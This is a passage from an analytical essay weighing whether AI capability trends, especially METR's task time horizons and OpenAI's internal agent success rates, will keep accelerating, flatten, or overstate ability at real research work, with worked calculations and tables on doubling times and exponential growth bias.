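The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's result on training compute addresses only part of this objection, because a company can also spend more on researchers, experiments and training data. METR says it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. If it did, the feedback is weaker than the 1.9 figure suggests, and the faster pace will last only as long as the spending keeps rising.

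Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind its rivals can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered this as an explanation for the strength of Claude Mythos Preview, along with chance, a larger training run and AI's help with research. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But catching up should end once a company is in front. Anthropic already had the leading model in METR's measurements in the spring, so this explanation fits the 2025 gains better than those of the past few months.

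Progress across the industry had also sped up for another reason. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models made a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. They appeared partway through METR's baseline period, so some of Anthropic's speed-up could be a delayed effect of their introduction.

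The AECI result may not extend to all kinds of work either. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration could be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. But METR also notes that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### What staff reports of uplift are worth

The most dramatic numbers are for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or team's work. According to Todd, Anthropic researchers typically said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos the average answer was four times, and in October users of the best internal model reported about 12 times. METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence because staff answered informally and with little effort.

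People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial (METR, 2026), AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. The true gain could be much higher, because some of the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI dropped out of the trial. METR's staff know these results well, and in a survey of AI users (METR, 2026) they reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

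Even an accurate figure for uplift would overstate the gain in progress, because experiments need computing power, which does not increase when people work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that all staff work would have to become about five times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If that relation continues as a power law, a true uplift of 12 times would make progress nearly three times as fast. That is around the upper end of METR's range, so the polls probably exaggerate uplift, or describe only the parts of the job where AI helps most.

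Counting code is a way to measure the speed-up without relying on self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that even so, standard economic models imply that AI coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives lower estimates for the speed-up in engineering work, of 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times some months later.

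These estimates make it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but they differ too much to give a value for *q*. The change in AECI is better evidence of the overall pace, but how much of that pace is due to AI is still a matter of judgement.

### How horizons could jump without a feedback loop

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose forecast for 2026 was too low, gives another reason to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Very long tasks usually split into shorter ones. A software team divides a year's work into pieces that take days, and most of the people writing them never need to understand the whole project. An AI system that could divide up the work, do the pieces and fit the results together could do the whole project. Its horizon could then go from days to a year without the long series of improvements that a steady trend implies.

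Errors are the main obstacle to completing a long project in short pieces. A working year of about 2,000 hours divides into 125 pieces of 16 hours each. If every piece has to be right, a system needs a 99.4% chance of getting each one right to have an even chance of completing the project. A system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at only about half of tasks that long.

Checking and retrying would help a great deal. If a test catches every failure and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, up to eight attempts per piece give a 61% chance of finishing the whole project. But real attempts are not independent. A system fails some tasks near its horizon every time, as GPT-5 does, so retrying them would achieve nothing. It would have to divide those tasks further or find another approach.

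Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for verifiable tasks such as software with good tests. It is weaker for projects where the parts affect one another or where nobody can tell until the end whether an early decision was right.

Such a jump would bend METR's curve upwards even if AI research had not sped up, so a bend in that curve is weak evidence for a feedback loop. Faster gains across many different tests, including short tasks, would be better evidence. Either the jump or a feedback loop would bring forward the date when AI can complete year-long software projects, but only the feedback loop would also speed up progress on skills that do not split into pieces, such as choosing which problem to work on.

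## The case that the curves will flatten

No quantity grows exponentially forever, so even people who expect advanced AI soon accept that the curve will level off. The dispute is about whether AI will reach the important milestones before it does. Those who expect the curve to flatten first argue either from the shape of METR's data or from the rising cost of each improvement.

### A logistic curve for METR's data

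Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used data to argue that the curves will flatten in a February 2026 preprint, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that it had already passed its inflection point, after which each month adds fewer hours to the horizon than the month before. METR had reported that such fits put the inflection point far in the future.

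Part of the disagreement comes from how each side measures error. On METR's logarithmic scale, predicting 4 seconds for a 2-second horizon is as bad as predicting 4 hours for a 2-hour one. The Pennsylvania researchers minimised the squared error on the ordinary scale, which makes the 2-hour error count about 13 million times as much as the 2-second error. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, which METR measures least precisely. They acknowledge that comparing the two fits in this way is not fair.

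Their more elaborate model treats overall ability as the product of base capabilities, which come from training larger models on more text, and reasoning capabilities, which start with OpenAI's o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Each follows its own logistic curve, so overall ability levels off once both have. In their fit, reasoning drove most of the gains of the past two years and will soon reach its inflection point. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

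They also prove that when several logistic curves level off one after another, the growth rate of their product falls each time, because each curve adds its own growth rate to the total while it is still far below its ceiling. Once the last curve passes its midpoint, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling. Progress could therefore look roughly exponential for a while even as its sources run out.

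This model has more parameters than METR's straight line, and the researchers tested it only on the data they used to fit it. They call multiplying the two parts a plausible assumption that needs much more checking. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

### What later models scored

Hammond, writing for FAI, thinks the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day of the preprint effectively debunked it. METR's leading score had been about six hours, for GPT-5.2. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, and the top score was 16 hours by May. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A horizon of 16 hours in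 spring was ahead of that trend, which is hard to reconcile with a curve past its inflection point.

The individual scores are noisy, and Lee warned in April that the apparent speed-up might be a statistical artefact. But the pace of the gains is another sign that ability was not levelling off. The horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024). It then grew ninefold in only 12 months, to six hours for GPT-5.2, even though the second gain was probably harder by Nguyen and Fithian's analysis.

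Hammond is right about the simple logistic curve but judged the two-part model too soon, because that model agreed with METR's exponential until July. Only later results can test it, and so far they count against it. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before, based partly on models that finished training between July and October. In late November, Kinniment and colleagues still described progress as rapid. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a rise of 16.4 points a year means the horizon doubles every 3.7 months.

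So the predicted plateau has not arrived on time, at least for tasks that a program can score. The broader hypothesis could still be true, because the researchers expect a plateau only if there is no new breakthrough as important as reasoning. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since people can attribute any further growth to such a breakthrough.

### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

Far below its ceiling *K*, a logistic curve *y* almost coincides with an exponential curve *E* that has the same starting growth rate. The exact relation between them is

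*y* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*K*)

Multiplying out gives *y* = *E* × (1 − *y*/*K*). Since *y*/*K* is the fraction *p* of the ceiling that the curve has reached,

*y* = *E* × (1 − *p*)

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, it is also a fraction *p* below the exponential it followed early on. At 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below. Its growth rate has fallen by the same fraction, so its current doubling time is the original one divided by 1 − *p*.

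| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doubling time, if it began at 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months |

METR's measurements cannot detect a gap of 10%. Even with the enlarged task set, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate (METR, 2026). Combining many models gives a better estimate of the growth rate, but METR's range for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, is much too wide to show an 11% slowdown.

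Curves with very different ceilings fit today's data about equally well. If the horizon is now 16 hours, a ceiling of 160 hours would mean that AI is at 10% of its limit and that its horizon will never quite reach a working month. A ceiling of 16,000 hours, or about eight working years, would mean that AI is at 0.1% of its limit.

The slowdown would also give little warning. A logistic curve that initially doubles every four months takes about 13 months to go from 10% of its ceiling to 50%. It grows fivefold in that time, while an exponential with the same initial doubling time grows ninefold. A forecaster would need most of those 13 months, and better measurements than METR now has, to distinguish the two curves with confidence.

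METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to describe past progress with an exponential, which is simpler, but it doesn't make the exponential a safe forecast. The data can still rule out some logistic curves. If all progress followed a single logistic curve and had passed its midpoint, the doubling time should by now be at least twice its original length, but METR's estimates have become shorter.

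A fairer test fits each curve to earlier models and checks how well it predicts later ones. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, judging them mainly by their predictions up to six months ahead. On three measures, the best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The Pennsylvania researchers divided the models the same way but used logistic curves. But none of Epoch's eight curves had a ceiling, so the test could not show whether a curve with one would have done better.

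Some people see a plateau in ordinary benchmark scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from March 2026, examines four charts that the management professor Ethan Mollick had offered as evidence of exponential progress. All four use percentages, so an exponential fit must eventually predict an impossible score. The fit for GDPval, OpenAI's test comparing models with professionals, would have passed 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, scores had risen from about 12% to 94% and were levelling off.

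The essay is right that these charts do not show exponential growth. But a percentage score levels off near 100% no matter how fast models improve, so the charts don't show AI slowing down either. Under the ECI's formula, steadily rising ability produces an S-curve on every benchmark.

### Diminishing returns to computing power

Rising costs could flatten the curves even if the data show no ceiling. More computing power makes models better, but each further gain costs much more than the last. OpenAI researchers measured this in 2020 and called the resulting formulas scaling laws. They found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls so slowly that halving it takes about 20 doublings of computing power, or a millionfold increase.

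Reasoning models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's o1 improved on a hard school mathematics competition roughly in a straight line as computing power rose on a logarithmic scale. In general form,

ability = *a* + *b* × log₂(computing power)

Each doubling of computing power adds the same *b* points, so steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, or about six doublings each time. In most fields, people would see such increases as a sign that a method was nearing its limits.

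Running the models can get more expensive too. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles, the best model in March 2026 was GPT-5.4, which cost $8.08 per attempt. The runner-up, GPT-5.2, cost $5.07, while Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27 and scored notably lower. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used about $2,400 worth of computing a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. If spending kept growing at that monthly rate for a year, it would rise nearly 300-fold.

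METR's trend could continue despite these diminishing returns, as long as resources keep growing at the same rate. If computing power grows exponentially, the formula gives a linear rise in ability, which on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If resources doubled half as often, the horizon would take twice as long to double, and it would stop growing only if resources stopped growing altogether.

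### Whether the inputs are still growing

Growth in one input to AI, the computing power of new chips, has already slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. But the capacity to run agents on all the chips sold so far grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026). Epoch AI expects that growth to slow as well.

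Electricity also limits growth. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site's power demand grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach nearly 15 gigawatts in three years. More efficient chips would reduce that demand, and companies can spread the work over several sites, but growth at this pace can't go on for many years.

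Yet capability has not depended on ever larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led all others at release, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. More than three years earlier, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so most of the 2026 models used less than five times as much. Another 70-fold increase would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁷.

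Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a company can reach the same ability a year later with a sixth of the computing power. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the cost argument, in which progress ends when companies can no longer afford much bigger training runs.

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, then effective computing power, their product, grows roughly 15-fold a year. That is 3.9 doublings, of which algorithms supply 2.6. If computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by about a third, and a four-month doubling time would become six months.

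The real slowdown would probably be worse. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A sixfold efficiency gain also has the same effect as a budget six times larger. It leaves the scaling law as steep as before, so researchers would have to find another such gain every year.

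Money could run short before electricity does. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that spending on data centres had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning these investments now cost more than their businesses bring in. But revenue can still grow quickly when ability grows slowly, because a slightly better model may be able to take over a whole job that its predecessor kept getting wrong. If each generation earns enough to pay for the next, spending can continue until companies run short of power, chips or data.

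A slowdown would delay distant milestones much more than near ones. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months for another year, then every eight months. It would reach a working month after 15 months instead of 14, but a working year after 44 months instead of 28. Someone who expects spending to run short around 2028 therefore has little reason to think the month-long horizon is far off.

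### New technologies and the gaps between them

The usual reply to all these arguments is that a long exponential can consist of many S-curves. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which kept rising through three or four generations of engines although each kind levelled off. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until they neared their limit, and then jets took over.

AI has already gone through one such change, when reasoning models arrived. Anyone who had extended the curve for earlier models would have underestimated what followed. Marcus thinks much of the more recent gain came less from larger models than from connecting models to conventional software, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. He takes this as evidence that scaling alone won't be enough, but the gain could also be another S-curve taking over from an older one.

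One reason to expect the gains from reasoning to slow is that the training behind them cannot keep growing as fast. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the ones it gets right. At first, this used only a small share of the computing power for training. If the share was 1%, a company could increase it fiftyfold with little change to its total budget. Once the share reaches half, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the budget. Results up to November 2026 show no clear sign of such a slowdown, perhaps because companies have also found better ways to train.

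S-curves add up to a steady exponential only if new technologies arrive often enough. If each one raises the ceiling tenfold, it allows about 3.3 more doublings, so a new one has to take over about every 13 months to keep a four-month doubling time. If the next one takes three years, the average doubling time over that period is about 11 months, even though growth may be very fast just after the new technology arrives.

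Nobody can say how long the flat stretches will last. The airspeed record rose through a run of engineering successes, then stopped rising because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. AI research went through "AI winters" from roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when funding and interest dried up. Yet these winters are hard to see on a chart of how well computers play chess, so whether progress stalled depends on what one measures.

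People who expect growth to continue reply that lists of its causes are always incomplete. When one method stops producing gains, companies move money and researchers to others, including some that outsiders haven't heard of, so forecasters who count only the known methods tend to predict a plateau too early. This is a good reason to give the trend some weight, but strong incentives do not guarantee success. Many people wanted Spain's economy to keep growing after 2009, but anyone who extended its earlier growth would have been badly wrong about the following decade.

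METR's series covers seven years and one clear change of technology, from base models to reasoning models. One change is too few to estimate how often they happen or how much each one adds. AI that speeds up research could shorten the time between such changes, but it might also use up the remaining gains from current methods sooner.

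## The case that benchmark trends overstate ability at real work

Some critics accept that METR's curve is real and may well continue, but doubt that it shows when AI will be able to do people's jobs. They think a model can get much better at tidy test tasks while improving more slowly at the untidy work that makes up most jobs. If they are right, forecasters are overestimating AI's present level, and correcting this would delay the milestone by a few doublings. Forecasters may also be assuming too short a doubling time, and a longer one would extend the whole wait.

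### Objections to METR's chart

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, starts from a list that METR published itself. Kwa and colleagues named five ways in which their tasks differ from real work:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgements.
- The AI never has to cooperate or compete with another agent.
- Few tasks require it to be sparing with a limited resource.
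- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them.

Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may shift during the project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

No model that Kwa and colleagues tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's longer tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's headline result, since those tasks are closest to what software engineers do. That is a fair complaint about how people read the chart. But the models tested were from spring 2025 and earlier, and success rates were rising about as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones. The result is therefore evidence that present ability is lower than the chart suggests, but it is only weak evidence about the doubling time.

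The chart's vertical axis also depends on a small group of people. For the 97 HCAST software tasks in METR's first set, Witkin counts 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task, by engineers whom METR found mainly through its staff's professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, but bonuses for success and speed weakened that incentive. On a task that took people eight hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour got another $400 for succeeding and $800 for being the fastest, so deliberately taking an extra hour earned $100 but risked losing the $800 bonus.

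If every tester still took twice as long as necessary, METR would have overestimated every horizon by one doubling, but the doubling time would be unaffected. The trend would be wrong only if people padded long tasks more than short ones. ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

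Leaked answers are a more serious problem. About a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, which may have been in models' training data. Witkin could confirm 35 of the 46 task families in METR's set. Of these, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Unlike slow testers, leaked answers could distort the doubling time itself, because growth would look too fast if later models had memorised more of them.

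Marcus objects mainly to the 50% success rate. When Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, some people worried that it had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%. Epoch AI also points out that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or higher.

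METR's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, the same curve implies the following for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon | Extra wait to reach 16 hours, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours 40 minutes to 4 hours | 8–10 months |
| 95% | 21–51 minutes | 17–22 months |
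| 99% | 2½–10 minutes | 27–34 months |

So requiring near-perfect reliability adds two or three years, if the trend continues. The bottom row is the least trustworthy because it relies on the far end of a curve that METR fitted mostly to other data. A model that always fails at certain tasks, however short, would never reach 99% reliability.

METR's tasks are also nearly all about software. As Marcus points out, a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of task. Marcus guessed that it would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how many online jobs AI can complete.

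There is better evidence that the recent speed-up may be narrow. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, two areas that AI companies have deliberately worked on and where computers can easily check answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

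### How agents do on real research tasks

All these objections concern what a benchmark leaves out. In September 2026, OpenAI published a measure closer to real work, the success rates of coding agents on tasks that its own researchers had given them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review the tasks and judge their outcomes, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

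These exclusions probably make agents look better than they are, because open-ended work is where outcomes are most often uncertain. The September figures also counted tasks on which the agent had human help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. The November update reports what agents complete on their own. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, OpenAI puts that rate at 35% in October, up from 13% in March.

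In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts such figures into time horizons and compares them with the benchmarks. At OpenAI, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, the task length for the same success rate is about nine minutes.

Naam estimates time horizons from ECI scores, assuming that the time horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates are nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than the real figures. The figure in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was more than 100 times too high.

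Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in AI's favour for failures the model didn't cause. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. Without this adjustment, the gap at OpenAI would be wider than 33-fold.

Other choices make the gap look larger. The nine hours is an extrapolation, because METR could not measure the newest models with its earlier tasks. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times the OpenAI figure. But Mythos is an older model from another company, so 15 is probably too low.

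METR and OpenAI may also base their task times on different kinds of people. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code and the aims, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten of the gap. A full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap, or about two doublings. OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time "a human" would take, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

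Even so, it would be badly wrong to read the chart as showing that an agent can reliably do a day's work for an AI researcher. OpenAI's description of its own progress could lead readers to a similar mistake. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet a month later its agents, working alone, failed most tasks of four to eight hours.

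### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's most important claim is that the gap keeps growing. According to Naam, the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Google published data for only one period, so the claim rests on OpenAI's data alone.

OpenAI's published rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. If one takes the middle of each range as its length (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and runs METR's curve through the two points for each month (23% and 13% in March, 46% and 35% in October), the result is:

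| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row supports Naam's view, since a horizon that doubles every 19 months would keep falling further behind the benchmarks. But the 50% row shows growth nearly as fast as METR's recent trend.

The 50% row is more reliable because it lies close to the measured points, while the 80% row extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If the October rates had been 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the 50% horizon would have changed only from 2.2 hours to 2.6, but the 80% horizon would have doubled to 34 minutes and kept pace with the 50% horizon. Results on shorter tasks would make the 80% figure more precise, but these two pairs of rates aren't enough to show that the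 gap is widening.

Failures unrelated to task length would also lower the 80% horizon. If a tenth of all requests were impossible for anyone, the October horizon for the rest would be 26 minutes instead of 16. Such failures matter more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of all failures.

METR gives every model the same test, but OpenAI's researchers decide each day which tasks to give their agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The rates overstate progress if researchers have learned which requests agents handle well, and understate it if they now delegate harder work of the same length. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which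 suggests that at least some of the bias is toward understating progress.

Agents are also much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

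Agents did worse at code than at communication, even though code is easier to test. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI is good at whatever a computer can check and bad at the rest. The comparison may be skewed by differences in task length or by a classifier that overrates well-written messages. Still, code that has to work inside a large existing system is very different from the self-contained programs in a benchmark, even if both come with tests.

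A low success rate also doesn't make agents useless. In an informal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, they typically said 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. An agent that fails half the time can be very useful to someone who can spot the failures quickly, but it is much further from replacing that person.

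### METR's tests of judgement

METR has tried to address some of these criticisms. In the title of its November update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". The update includes some tasks on which success is partly a matter of opinion.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers, who design such evaluations themselves, scored the designs and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

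But the models' judgement was improving. METR described the best designs a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A design can evidently be above that bar and still be of no use to METR's staff. Ratings like these can show improvement but can't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

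OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. Researchers complain that agents lack "research taste", and TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

AI may be contributing slightly more to new research ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Some of them described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was human but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the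 ideas they named. These are recollections from a few people at one company about the part of research that is hardest to score. But one of the researchers had no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long.

### When a shortfall costs only a few doublings

People who expect advanced AI soon can accept nearly all of this and reply that a constant shortfall only delays each milestone. A 33-fold shortfall takes five doublings to make up, or 20 months at four months each, and a hundredfold one takes 27 months. On this view, Naam has shown that benchmark forecasts are about two years early, which is a useful correction but little reason to think advanced AI is far off.

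The reply works only if both abilities double equally often. If benchmark horizons double every *d* months and real-work horizons every *D* months, then

gap after *t* months = present gap × 2^(*t*/*d* − *t*/*D*)

When *D* equals *d*, the exponent is zero and the gap stays the same. When *D* is longer than *d*, the gap grows exponentially. The table starts from Naam's figures (a real-work horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success and a 33-fold gap) and assumes that benchmark horizons double every four months.

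| Doubling time at real work | Gap after one year | Time to a working day (8 hours) | Time to a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33-fold | 20 months | 37 months |
| 6 months | 66-fold | 29 months | 56 months |
| 8 months | 93-fold | 39 months | 74 months |
| 12 months | 132-fold | 59 months | 111 months |
| 19 months | 170-fold | 93 months | 177 months |

In the top row, agents could reliably do a month's work about three years from now. In the bottom row, which uses the doubling time from the rough 80% calculation above, reaching that point would take nearly 15 years. Benchmark results could keep doubling every four months in either case, so they wouldn't show which row was true.

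There is good reason to expect AI to improve faster at benchmark tasks than at research judgement. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which works well if a program can check thousands of attempts. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the answer takes a long time to arrive, as with the choice of what to research next. A company can therefore train models directly on tasks that resemble METR's, but research judgement has to improve through more general gains or through slower and more expensive feedback.

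For research work that agents can already partly do, something like the top two rows seems most likely, with a wide margin of error. The 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled in about five months, and Kwa and colleagues found similar growth on messy and clean tasks, so the measurements so far do not support the bottom row. Judgement has no comparable series, and a much longer doubling time is quite possible there. A milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher needs both abilities, so its date would depend on whichever develops more slowly.

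### What happens outside the benchmarks

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Even with better tests, a forecaster could predict every time horizon correctly and still be years off about when AI will change most jobs, because that also depends on how fast people and organisations adapt.

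OpenAI shows how quickly an organisation can change when it wants to. By October 2026 its researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, Infobae reports. Few employers have staff who build the tools they use, or could spend $2,400 a day on agents for a typical researcher. Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger reason to expect delay in the wider economy than in AI research, where the main obstacle is more likely to be judgement.

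## Whether people misjudge exponential growth

Schrittwieser, who makes the comparison with Covid, and Hammond, who writes of "exponential blindness", both assume that people underestimate fast growth. Psychologists have studied this tendency, which they call exponential growth bias, for about 50 years. They have good evidence that it is real and often large, at least when people guess instead of calculating. It is much less clear that the bias explains why many people think advanced AI is far off.

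### How large the error is

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index and asked them to predict intuitively what it would be five years later. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer was 22,026. Ninety per cent of the participants predicted less than half the correct value.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put the error into a formula. When a quantity grows as e^(*bx*), people extend it as if it grew as

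(*α* × e^(*βb*))^*x*

Here *b* is the true growth rate, *α* is a general willingness to name large numbers, and *β* is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If *α* is 1, someone with the first value would estimate 403 and someone with the second would estimate 181, when the correct answer is 22,026.

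An error of this size would badly distort a forecast of AI. Someone who perceives only a fifth of the growth rate would mistake a doubling time of four months for one of 20 months. Going from a 16-hour time horizon to one of a working month requires 3.4 doublings, so they would expect it to take 68 months instead of 14.

*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and warns researchers against citing it uncritically. But the basic finding does not depend on that study. For *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation on how people judge AI progress, Meikle (2018) asked 455 Americans what one dollar in a bank would grow to after 20 and 40 years. Each person got one of six yearly rates of return and had to guess without a calculator or scratch paper. The table gives the 20-year results for four of the rates. The typical guess is the true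 value minus the median error, which assumes the guess was too low, as most were.

| Yearly growth | True value | Typical guess | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3 | 61% |
| 25% | $87 | $21 | 80% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $40 | 98% |
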